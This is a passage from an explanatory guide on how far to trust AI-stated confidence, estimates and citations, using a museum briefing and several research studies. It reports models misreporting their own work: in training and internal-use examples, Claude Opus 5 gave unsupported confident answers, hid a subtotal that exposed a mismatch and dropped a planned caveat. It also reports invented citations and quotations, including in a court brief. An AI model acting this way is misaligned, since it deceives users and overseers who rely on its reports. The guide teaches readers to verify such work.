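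With the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a rating had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and 9% had one below 50. Sánchez, who works for Toryx, later found that the marking program had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Provisional re-marking lowered the 72% to about 50%. Confident errors were common under either marking, but their exact share is uncertain.

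His figures also show what would happen if a user checked only the answers rated below 90. The following counts use the original marking and leave out four unrated answers.

| Model and folder | Answers to check | Wrong answers found | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 26 of 123 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 0 of 123 | 0 | 21 |
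| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |

Fable 5's ratings were useful for choosing which answers to check. With the full folder, checking the lowest-rated three in ten or so would find about six in ten of its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave a low rating, but the few it gave were worth following up, since four of its five answers rated below 90 were wrong. A user who trusted every answer rated 90 or above would have missed errors from both models.

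Users who check a model's least confident answers first can also end up checking the wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models saw three handwritten exam answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, so formality was a misleading clue to age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident on average when they were wrong. Confidence was unrelated to correctness in GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and only weakly related in Claude Fable 5. For the first three models, starting with the least confident answers would have been a worse way to find errors than picking answers at random.

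GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the example of a model that reports 80% confidence every time. When the prompt gave no background about the texts, its average confidence was 64% and it was right 63% of the time, but across the experiment, the answers it rated higher were no more likely to be right than those it rated lower. Ratings from different models also meant very different things. Fable 5 averaged 67% confidence and got 94% right, while DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% and got 23% right, less than the one in three expected from guessing.

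Lee used only three texts and chose them because they were misleading, so we can't tell from the study how often this happens. But claims in a briefing can mislead in the same way, most likely when they sound typical. Many museums close on Mondays, for example, so a model may be highly confident that the one in the briefing does too, even if it closes on Tuesdays.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain better information about its reliability than the confidence it states. Researchers read this information with a *probe*, a small statistical model trained to predict from the language model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes for two open-weight reasoning models on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. Across four sets of factual questions, the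 probes' calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence.

The largest difference was on questions about people, places and other named things, where Qwen3-14B's calibration error was 0.529 and the probe's was 0.014. Ranking improved much less, from 0.812 to 0.913. Some of the probe's advantage probably comes from its training on marked answers, which adjusted its confidence to a justified level. But rescaling the model's stated ratings would not change their order, so the better ranking must come from some information in the internal activity that the stated number leaves out.

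The probe mainly identified which questions a model tended to get right, so this result doesn't mean that the model had the right answer internally and gave a different one. When a model had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe was poor at telling them apart, and did no better than choosing the most frequent answer. This fits Cheang and colleagues' objection that internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its training.

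In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-14B named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first UK city to be European City of Culture. The model put its confidence at 85%, while the probe gave 66%. The probe's lower number was an improvement, but a user would hardly have taken it as a warning.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) supports the same conclusion in a study of five open-weight models, including Qwen3-14B. Probes applied after the model had answered reduced calibration error by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, but only 0.06 on maths. They improved ranking by 0.07 to 0.15.

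A museum employee can't attach a probe to a chat assistant, but developers may be able to train models to give more accurate confidence levels. Xi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B to give confidence levels based on the probe's, and the model's calibration error on unfamiliar sets of questions fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

### Unreported doubts in Claude Opus 5

Sometimes doubt appears in the model's written reasoning but not in its reply. For its system card on Opus 5, Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the reasoning didn't support, usually in maths.

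In one case, Opus 5 was given a puzzle about a flattened cube. The picture was unclear, so in its reasoning the model settled on B, guessing that this was the usual answer to such puzzles. Its reply then gave a geometric explanation of why only one option could be correct, although the model had never done that analysis. More rarely, the answer in the reply differed from the one in the reasoning. For example, the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning, then reported 0.82 without explaining the change.

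These episodes come from training, so they don't show how often the released model behaves this way. But people who tried pre-release versions also complained that the model made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and often withdrew them theatrically. Anthropic found an omission that looked more deliberate while monitoring internal use of the model. Opus 5 calculated an answer of 3,300 to an accounting question, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose one close to 3,600. In its reasoning, it decided to leave out a subtotal that would have revealed the mismatch. Fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored contained misleading accounts at least this serious.

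Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. These repeatedly showed that when the model invented facts, its internal activity represented them as fabrications. If so, the model had information that would have been very useful to the reader. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic devotes one sentence to this finding and gives no example or rate. Most of the analysis used an early version of the model, and the transcripts had already been flagged as concerning by its monitoring, so the analysis can't show how often the released model knowingly invents facts in ordinary work. The descriptions are also a model's interpretation of the activity and could be wrong.

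The expense audit described earlier comes from the same analysis. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would note that overlapping rules had counted one receipt twice, but it left the note out of its report. The prompt didn't mention grading, yet when the model wrote that it would include the note, the tool described internal activity about a grader who might be lenient and probably wouldn't care.

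The overlap appeared in the written reasoning, so finding that problem did not require access to the model's internal activity. If the museum's assistant shows its reasoning, or a summary of it, the staff member can look there for assumptions and for caveats the model planned to include, then check that they appear in the reply. This won't catch everything, since the thoughts about a grader never appeared in the written reasoning. An early version of the model may also have behaved differently from the released one.

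Other results for Opus 5 are more favourable. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, it was much better than other recent Claude models at admitting its own bad or lazy work, and it reported every problem in the planted-flaw test. In another test, a colleague gave it a faulty command for unfamiliar software and asked for something similar. Opus 5 nearly always consulted the documentation before running anything. These results suggest that it handles uncertainty better when it has something to check.

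### Answering from memory

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics, without letting it search or open documents. Its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 declined 17 fewer questions in every 100, and about a third of the extra answers were false. Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

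The net score on this test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so the score favours answering any question the model is more likely than not to get right. A board paper needs a stricter rule. If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, a claim is worth including only when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) is positive, which means *p* must be above 90%. The staff member will therefore probably want more blanks than the model leaves by default, and should ask for them.

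### Asking for the basis of each claim

A percentage gives the staff member nothing to look up. It is more useful to ask what each claim is based on:

> For each numbered claim, say whether it comes from a source you opened in this conversation, from memory, or from an inference. For a source, name it and quote the passage. For an inference, give the steps. If you don't know whether the claim is true, write "I don't know". Don't change any claims.

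This request belongs in the conversation that produced the briefing, because a new conversation would have no record of the sources opened there. Each answer leads to a different check.

| Basis | Example claim | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source opened | Attendance last year was 90,000 | Open the file and find the passage |
| Memory | The ropeworks closed in 1962 | Find a source or cut the claim |
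| Inference | Most visitors to the new site will come on foot | Check each step and what it assumes |
| "I don't know" | A similar museum's second site drew 60,000 visitors in its first year | Find out or cut the claim |

The stated basis is also generated text, so it can be false. During training, Opus 5 sometimes invented citations or the contents of files for work it hadn't done. But the staff member can use a file name and a quotation to find the evidence, which a percentage doesn't allow. If the assistant displays a log of the files and web pages it opened, that log is better evidence than its own account. A claim attributed to a source that isn't in the log should go back on the list as unsupported.

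Asking about each claim separately matters because true and false statements can appear side by side. While helping Sánchez prepare his paper, Fable 5 gave him accurate tables from his results along with three unsupported claims about how the study worked. He noticed no obvious difference in tone or confidence. After he checked the documents, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, but a briefing that mixes accurate figures with explanations could easily have the same problem.

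Inviting a model to say "I don't know" gives it an alternative to guessing. In Sánchez's experiment, the required format included an answer and a confidence rating, and no model declined to answer. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused to guess the writers' ages in 15 of Lee's sessions without being invited to, so at least some current models will decline to answer. A model given the option may still guess when it should say it doesn't know.

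If the staff member also wants percentages, it makes sense to ask for them after the draft is finished, with a reasoning mode on, and to compare ratings only within one model's list. The request can define the scale, for instance with 50 meaning a coin toss. The visitor estimate needs a range with reasons instead of a single percentage.

Low ratings and "I don't know" answers can move a claim up the checking list, but a high rating shouldn't take a claim off the list if a mistake in it would affect the board's decision. None of these studies tested this procedure as a whole, but it limits the damage if the ratings turn out to be useless. The board will vote on spending £1.4 million, so somebody should compare that figure with the surveyor's report even if the model's stated certainty is 99%.

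## Telling a guess from an estimate reasoned from bounds

The surveyor's report can settle what the repairs cost, but no document records how many people will visit a site that hasn't opened. The briefing has to estimate that number. Suppose the model's draft does so in one sentence:

> We expect about 150,000 visits a year, based on the local population, typical visiting rates and the capacity of the building.

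This reads like the result of a calculation. The model may have done one, or it may have produced a figure that sounded right and then listed the factors such figures usually depend on.

A *reasoned estimate* follows from stated inputs and limits, and changes when they do. If half as many people lived nearby, the estimate would fall by about half. A *guess* can come with the same explanation without depending on it, so it might stay near 150,000 whatever the population. A guess may be close to the truth, but a trustee who doubts it can't get a new figure by questioning the visiting rate, as they could with a reasoned estimate.

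### Working out the visitor estimate

A *bound* is a value that a quantity can't plausibly exceed or fall below, with a reason that somebody can check. Suppose 600,000 people live within an hour of the ropeworks, and museums of this kind get between 5 and 15 visits a year for every 100 people nearby. The existing site had 90,000 visits last year, or 15 for every 100 people in the same area, so the upper rate assumes that the new site will be as popular as the old one. The two rates give

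600,000 × 5% = 30,000 visits and 600,000 × 15% = 90,000 visits.

The building's capacity sets a separate limit. If it holds 100 people at a time, is open eight hours a day and visitors stay for about two hours, it can take 400 people a day. Across 300 opening days, that comes to 120,000.

The draft's figure of 150,000 is above both upper limits. It would require a visiting rate of 25%, or 500 visitors on every opening day, so it can't have come from these inputs, even if the draft presents it that way. It might have come from other inputs, such as a larger area that includes tourists, but then the briefing should state them. A guess of 70,000 would have been harder to catch because it falls within both limits.

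If the board wants a single number, the *geometric midpoint* of the range is a reasonable choice:

√(30,000 × 90,000) ≈ 52,000.

The ordinary average is 60,000. The geometric midpoint is a factor of 1.73 from each bound, which suits this estimate because the uncertainty comes from a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of three. But the midpoint is only as reliable as the bounds, and calculating it adds no evidence about visitors.

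Efforts to narrow the range should focus mostly on the visiting rate. Even if the population could be anywhere from 500,000 to 700,000, the factor on either side of the midpoint would grow only from 1.73 to about 1.78, assuming errors in the two inputs are independent, so a better population count would hardly help. Attendance at other museums' second sites, divided by the number of people living near them, would help much more. If those sites had rates of 7% to 10%, the range would shrink to between 42,000 and 60,000 visits. The Harbour Street survey can't supply the rate, because applying its 76% to the whole area would give about 456,000 visits, nearly four times what the building can hold.

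Whether a narrower range is worth the effort depends on the vote. If the site needs 25,000 visits a year to cover its costs, every figure in the range is high enough. If it needs 50,000, the board can't tell from this range whether the site would pay for itself.

### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Asking the model for a range it is 90% sure of would be quicker. Researchers judge such ranges by their *coverage*, the share that contain the true value. If a model gives a hundred 90% ranges, about 90 should contain the true value.

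In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured coverage with FermiEval, a test they developed at Stanford. Its Fermi questions ask for the rough size of something that people can estimate but rarely look up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The 500 test questions came from Science Olympiad, a school competition. Models gave each range in whole powers of ten, such as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴, so they only had to get the number of zeros roughly right.

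On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. The models were small and had instructions to keep replies under 256 tokens, which left little room to work through an estimate.

Coverage alone would reward useless answers, since a range from zero to a billion visitors is certain to contain the truth. The *Winkler score* therefore counts the width of a range as well as any miss:

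score = width + (2 ÷ *α*) × distance from the range to the truth,

where *α* is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows and the distance is zero if the truth is inside. For a 90% range *α* is 0.1, so a miss costs 20 times its distance. Lower scores are better. The table scores three possible 90% ranges for the museum, in thousands of visits.

| Range | Score if 52,000 visits | Score if 100,000 visits |
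|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 54,000 | 4 | 4 + 20 × 46 = 924 |
| 30,000 to 90,000 | 60 | 60 + 20 × 10 = 260 |
| 20,000 to 120,000 | 100 | 100 |

The Winkler score favors the narrowest range that contains the true value and heavily penalizes a narrow range that misses it. Like the Brier score, it gives the best expected result to someone who reports what they actually believe.

Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the models' ranges. They took 500 practice questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range. They then widened every new range by the same amount, chosen so that the widened ranges would have included the required share of the practice answers. This brought coverage close to the target and cut the average Winkler score for 99% ranges by 59%. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone.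 The correction works only if the new questions resemble the practice ones.

A museum could do something similar with its own records, but to correct a 90% range it would need at least nine past ranges, all produced in the same way and with known outcomes. Few museums will have that many. With exactly nine, the museum would use the largest miss as the correction. If attendance in that case was 1.4 times the upper limit, the museum would divide the lower end of the new range by 1.4 and multiply the upper end by 1.4, which gives about 21,000 to 126,000. The building's capacity then limits the upper end to 120,000.

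Epstein and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from a kind of tunnel vision, in which a model bases each answer on only a subset of the possibilities and treats that subset as complete. If the subset holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range will contain the truth about 64% of the time (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range about 59% of the time. This resembles the flat pattern they found, but they call the explanation an assumption, and others could fit. They also prove that, under this assumption, combining the ranges from many separate runs would recover the missing possibilities, but they report no experiment that tried this.

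Newer models have better coverage, at least on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about news events after the models' training data ended. The models could search an archive of earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. Coverage fell as the numbers got larger, from more than 80% for most models on values between 1 and 10 to less than 65% on values above 100,000. The models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so an unusually wide range is a useful warning.

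Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, got much worse results from models of about the same age. They asked the models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results. In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse overall and more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error.

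The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage usually describes only the error from surveying a limited number of people. A model that read the request this way would give a narrow range even if it had little idea of the percentage. The museum should ask for a range that will contain the actual attendance nine times in ten. Stating how often the range should be right also helps. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68.2% of the time when the prompt didn't state this. Both studies predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

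### Why asking "did you guess?" is weak evidence

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for a simple sum, so the staff member can't rely on its answer if they ask whether it calculated the 150,000 or guessed it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered short questions. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once, one for the approximate total and one for the exact last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The answer was right although the explanation was false, so a false explanation doesn't prove that a figure is wrong.

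The model's explanations were more worrying on harder questions. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than seeing how the model reached its answer. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is also old. But Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, appears to have behaved the same way during training, when it guessed the answer to the flattened-cube puzzle and then gave a geometric proof.

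Working backwards is a particular risk for forecasts. If the staff member mentioned that the director hopes for 150,000 visits, the model might have started from that figure and chosen reasons to support it.

Reasoning models often leave such influences out of their written reasoning. In the usual experiment, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. When Anthropic researchers did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

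*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints about what the user believed in only 53.9% of cases. These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In Young's study, three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

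A keyword search found that models acknowledged an influence in about 87.5% of their written working but only 28.6% of their replies. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, since a reply to a multiple-choice question can be very short and nobody had asked the models to list influences. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed the same experiments and found that the working and the reply diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the staff member reads the working for dropped caveats, it is also worth looking for any mention of a hoped-for figure.

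Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept, but the researchers call this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

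Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't yet establish introspection. A model might detect only that something is unusual, not that someone has changed its internal activity. They tested this by adding cases in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often misclassified these as cases where someone had changed their internal activity, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models used in the original study, so it's still unknown whether the objection applies to those models.

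They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple programs given only the input did about as well, so the models may not have needed to use information about their internal activity. The museum's question has the same problem. A model might reply "yes, that was a guess" because attendance forecasts often are guesses, and a stranger could give the same answer without knowing how the model got 150,000.

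The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on introspection mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But in another study, a model's judgments about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgments did. Even the favourable result may mean only that a model can simulate what it would do, which is different from knowing how it produced an earlier figure.

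The staff member risks little by accepting a model's label of "guess", because the figure needs more work either way. The staff member still has to check whether the stated inputs support a figure that the model has labeled as not a guess.

### Testing the figure

It is easiest to test an estimate if the model gives its bounds before it gives a figure. The staff member can start a new conversation, leave out the 150,000 and anybody's hopes, and write:

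> Estimate the annual visits to a second museum site. About 600,000 people live within an hour of it. The building can take 400 visitors a day and will open 300 days a year. First give a number the answer is almost certainly above and one it is almost certainly below, each with a reason I can check. Then give a range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten, and your best single estimate. Show the arithmetic.

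A model can use written bounds only if it writes them before its estimate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested prompts that asked for a lower bound, an upper bound and their geometric midpoint, along with four other ways of breaking up a Fermi question. Together, these prompts reduced the error of a five-model team by 4.6%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. The prompts also told the models to give the final figure before the reasoning, with thinking modes off. The written bounds came too late to affect the figure, so the experiment doesn't show how well bounds work when they come first.

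Asking for bounds first doesn't guarantee that the model will base its estimate on them. A reasoning model may settle on a figure in its hidden reasoning, then choose bounds to fit around it. It may also invent the bounds, which is why the user asks for reasons that someone can check.

The next test is to change one input. In another new conversation, the staff member sends the same request with 300,000 people instead of 600,000. If the visiting rates stay the same, the best figure should fall from about 52,000 to about 26,000. The size of the response is

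response = log(new estimate ÷ old estimate) ÷ log(new input ÷ old input).

A response of 1 means the estimate moved in proportion to the input, and 0 means it didn't move. If halving the population only reduces an estimate from 150,000 to 130,000, the response is about 0.2, which suggests that the population had little effect on the estimate.

There can also be a good reason for an estimate not to change in proportion to an input. With 1.2 million people nearby, the visiting rates alone would give 60,000 to 180,000 visits, but the building has capacity for only 120,000. The geometric midpoint of the remaining range, 60,000 to 120,000, is about 85,000, so doubling the population doesn't double the estimate.

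Fortuna and Bertalanič found a related weakness when they gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 open-weight models. When one question's true answer was ten times another's, the models' estimates typically differed by a factor of only about three to six. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and all 15 tended to overestimate quantities below a million, a range that would include a museum's annual attendance. The study compared different questions, so it doesn't show what happens when a user changes one input.

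A proportional response is consistent with reasoning but doesn't prove it, because the model might have scaled a guess. That is one reason to run the test in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier figure. The test also can't show whether either population figure is right or whether the visiting rate makes sense.

Repeating the original request in five new conversations shows how stable the estimate is. Replies of 40,000, 65,000, 90,000, 150,000 and 220,000 would suggest that the model has no firm basis for any of them. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the error that all of a model's answers to a question had in common accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variation in errors. At that rate, the number of independent answers that *N* repeated answers are worth is

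*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × 0.906).

Thirty answers from the same model give about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and combining them reduced the model's error by a median of only 1.7%. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement shrank by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than teams made up of copies of each one. However, no mixture of models did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The study didn't include leading commercial models or any that reason before answering, and the errors of those models may vary more between runs.

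A related study, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), predicted the spread of a model's numerical answers from its internal activity. In tests on two Llama models, the predicted 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own answers. The ranges predicted the model's outputs well, but they don't show whether those outputs are close to the truth.

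The last test is to rebuild the estimate in a spreadsheet, with one cell for each input. For the upper end of the range, the formula is

=MIN(600000\*15%, 400\*300),

which takes the smaller of the demand and the building's capacity. This is an outside check, and it shows whether the stated inputs produce the stated figure without relying on the model's account of what it did. It would have exposed the 150,000 immediately.

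Using a spreadsheet for the multiplication doesn't correct wrong inputs. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and had a program multiply them. The estimates got worse, and the share that were wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The researchers concluded that exact arithmetic doesn't help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong guess. The staff member still has to check the population against official figures, the visiting rates against other museums' records, and the daily capacity with whoever manages the building.

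If the inputs hold up and the spreadsheet reproduces the result, it no longer matters much whether the model originally guessed. The briefing can then give the board the estimate and the assumptions behind it:

> We expect between 30,000 and 90,000 visits a year, with a middle figure of about 52,000. This assumes 5 to 15 visits for every 100 people living within an hour, and our existing site gets 15. The building could take at most 120,000 visits a year. We haven't used the Harbour Street survey because it covers one street and people who say they will visit don't always come.

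## Checking sources and quotations

A trustee who doubts the visiting rate can ask for the attendance records behind it. For most of the briefing's other claims, the trustee would have to rely on its 12 citations and 5 quotations. Suppose one of the citations reads:

> Harding, L. and Osei, P. (2019). Second-site effects in regional museums. *Journal of Museum Economics*, 14(2), 112–130.

This article doesn't exist, but nothing in the reference shows that. References follow a strict pattern, so a model trained on millions of them can produce plausible surnames, titles and page ranges for an article that was never written. Legal citations have the same problem. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court cases about such errors, says that the only way to know whether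 a case exists is to look it up.

A model reviewing its own work can rely only on its training, and a real article about regional museums could be just as unfamiliar to it as an invented one. The user can confirm that a cited article exists by opening it.

### Four separate checks

Finding the source is only the beginning, because a real source can still be misquoted, irrelevant or out of date.

| Check | Question | How the briefing could fail |
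|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a source with this author, title and date? | Nobody wrote the article by Harding and Osei |
| Quotation | Do these exact words appear in it? | The surveyor wrote that the roof is "in poor condition", and the briefing quotes "beyond repair" |
| Support | Does it back the claim? | The source counts visits to a museum's main site, and the briefing cites it for a second site |
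| Currency | Is it still valid? | The building-cost guide has a newer edition with higher prices |

Charlotin sorts errors in court filings in much the same way, into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated advice. A filing can fail several checks without citing an invented case. One Georgia lawyer's filing, which he lists under January 2026, had three false quotations, a misrepresented ruling and a ruling that another court had overturned.

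The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from court cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half of the errors. Misrepresentations and false quotations are probably more common than these figures suggest, since invented cases are the easiest for a court to catch.

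Even checking that a source exists takes some care. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, the judge attached a copy of an invented ruling to his opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the full text of the fake ruling, with links to the other fake cases it cited. The databases removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same reference number. The staff member should therefore open the search result and compare its author, title and date with the citation.

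An AI answer at the top of a search page doesn't count as a source. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that didn't exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

### The brief that Claude corrected

In a Louisiana personal injury case, a lawyer asked a model to repair its own quotations. The plaintiff said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store. Before trial, his lawyer asked the court to keep several kinds of evidence from the jury, including a $1.26 million award from an earlier lawsuit.

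A lawyer had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards wrote in his order of 18 May 2026 that "Claude just made up more stuff" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*, 2026).

The judge had found the errors while deciding the lawyer's request. Edwards (2026) explained in an earlier order of 7 April, *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, that he became suspicious of a sentence in the brief about how courts treat awards from earlier lawsuits. The brief cited two rulings for it, but neither discussed earlier settlements or verdicts. One of them also didn't contain the phrase that the brief quoted from it, and the page cited for that phrase was about sanctions.

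Edwards then checked other citations and found six more false quotations, attributed to five more rulings. Two had one wrong word each, "policy" instead of "purpose" and "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". The other four didn't appear in the rulings at all, including one that the brief said a New York court had "emphasized".

All seven rulings are real. A person or program that checked only for existence would have approved every one of them.

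The clerk did the hard part by noticing that the first draft contained false quotations. But the lawyer apparently didn't give Claude the correct wording, and a model that doesn't open the ruling can only delete an invented quotation or replace it with another guess. Nobody then checked the quotations in the new version.

Edwards commended the lawyer for his candour, but fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about AI in legal practice. The lawyer said that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation in future. Lowe's had wanted the judge to consider sanctions for the whole firm, as Mealey's reported in *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). Despite the errors, Edwards granted the lawyer's request in part.

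A citation can also become wrong after someone has checked it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) quotes a lawyer who found authorities on Westlaw, put them in a brief and then used Microsoft's Copilot to improve the grammar and phrasing. The post attributes the brief's invented citations to that edit. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025), Anthropic's lawyers blamed the use of Claude to format citations for a faulty citation in an expert's declaration. The museum should check its sources after the last AI edit, or use a diff to confirm that the edit didn't change the references or quotations. Even if the references are unchanged, a source may no longer support a claim whose meaning the edit changed.

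### What the case counts show

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

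The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

His explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they depend on three things at once:

cases counted = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share of those that a court catches and reports.

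Nobody can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. A hundred cases could come from 10,000 filings if 2% contain an error and courts report half of them, or from 100,000 filings if 0.5% contain an error and courts report a fifth. Counts for the latest quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) adds that the details of how he collects his data are not openly documented.

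The number of cases varies by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached its own to 797. In Canada, the number is rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the website Courtready.ca recorded 104 Canadian decisions about problematic AI use in all of 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026.

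The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. He warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors, and his list includes suspected and disputed cases.

Consultancy reports, unlike court filings, usually have no opponent or judge with a reason to look up each citation. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, had noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book she hadn't written. The following month, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health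 workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations.

In a lawsuit about social media, the Louisiana attorney general's office said that none of the 17 articles listed in an expert's report existed, and neither did any of its 12 quotations, according to a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh quoted in ayjay's *due diligence*. Several links in the reference list were dead or led to unrelated pages, so anyone who clicked on a few would have found the problem within minutes.

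### Search tools and automatic checkers

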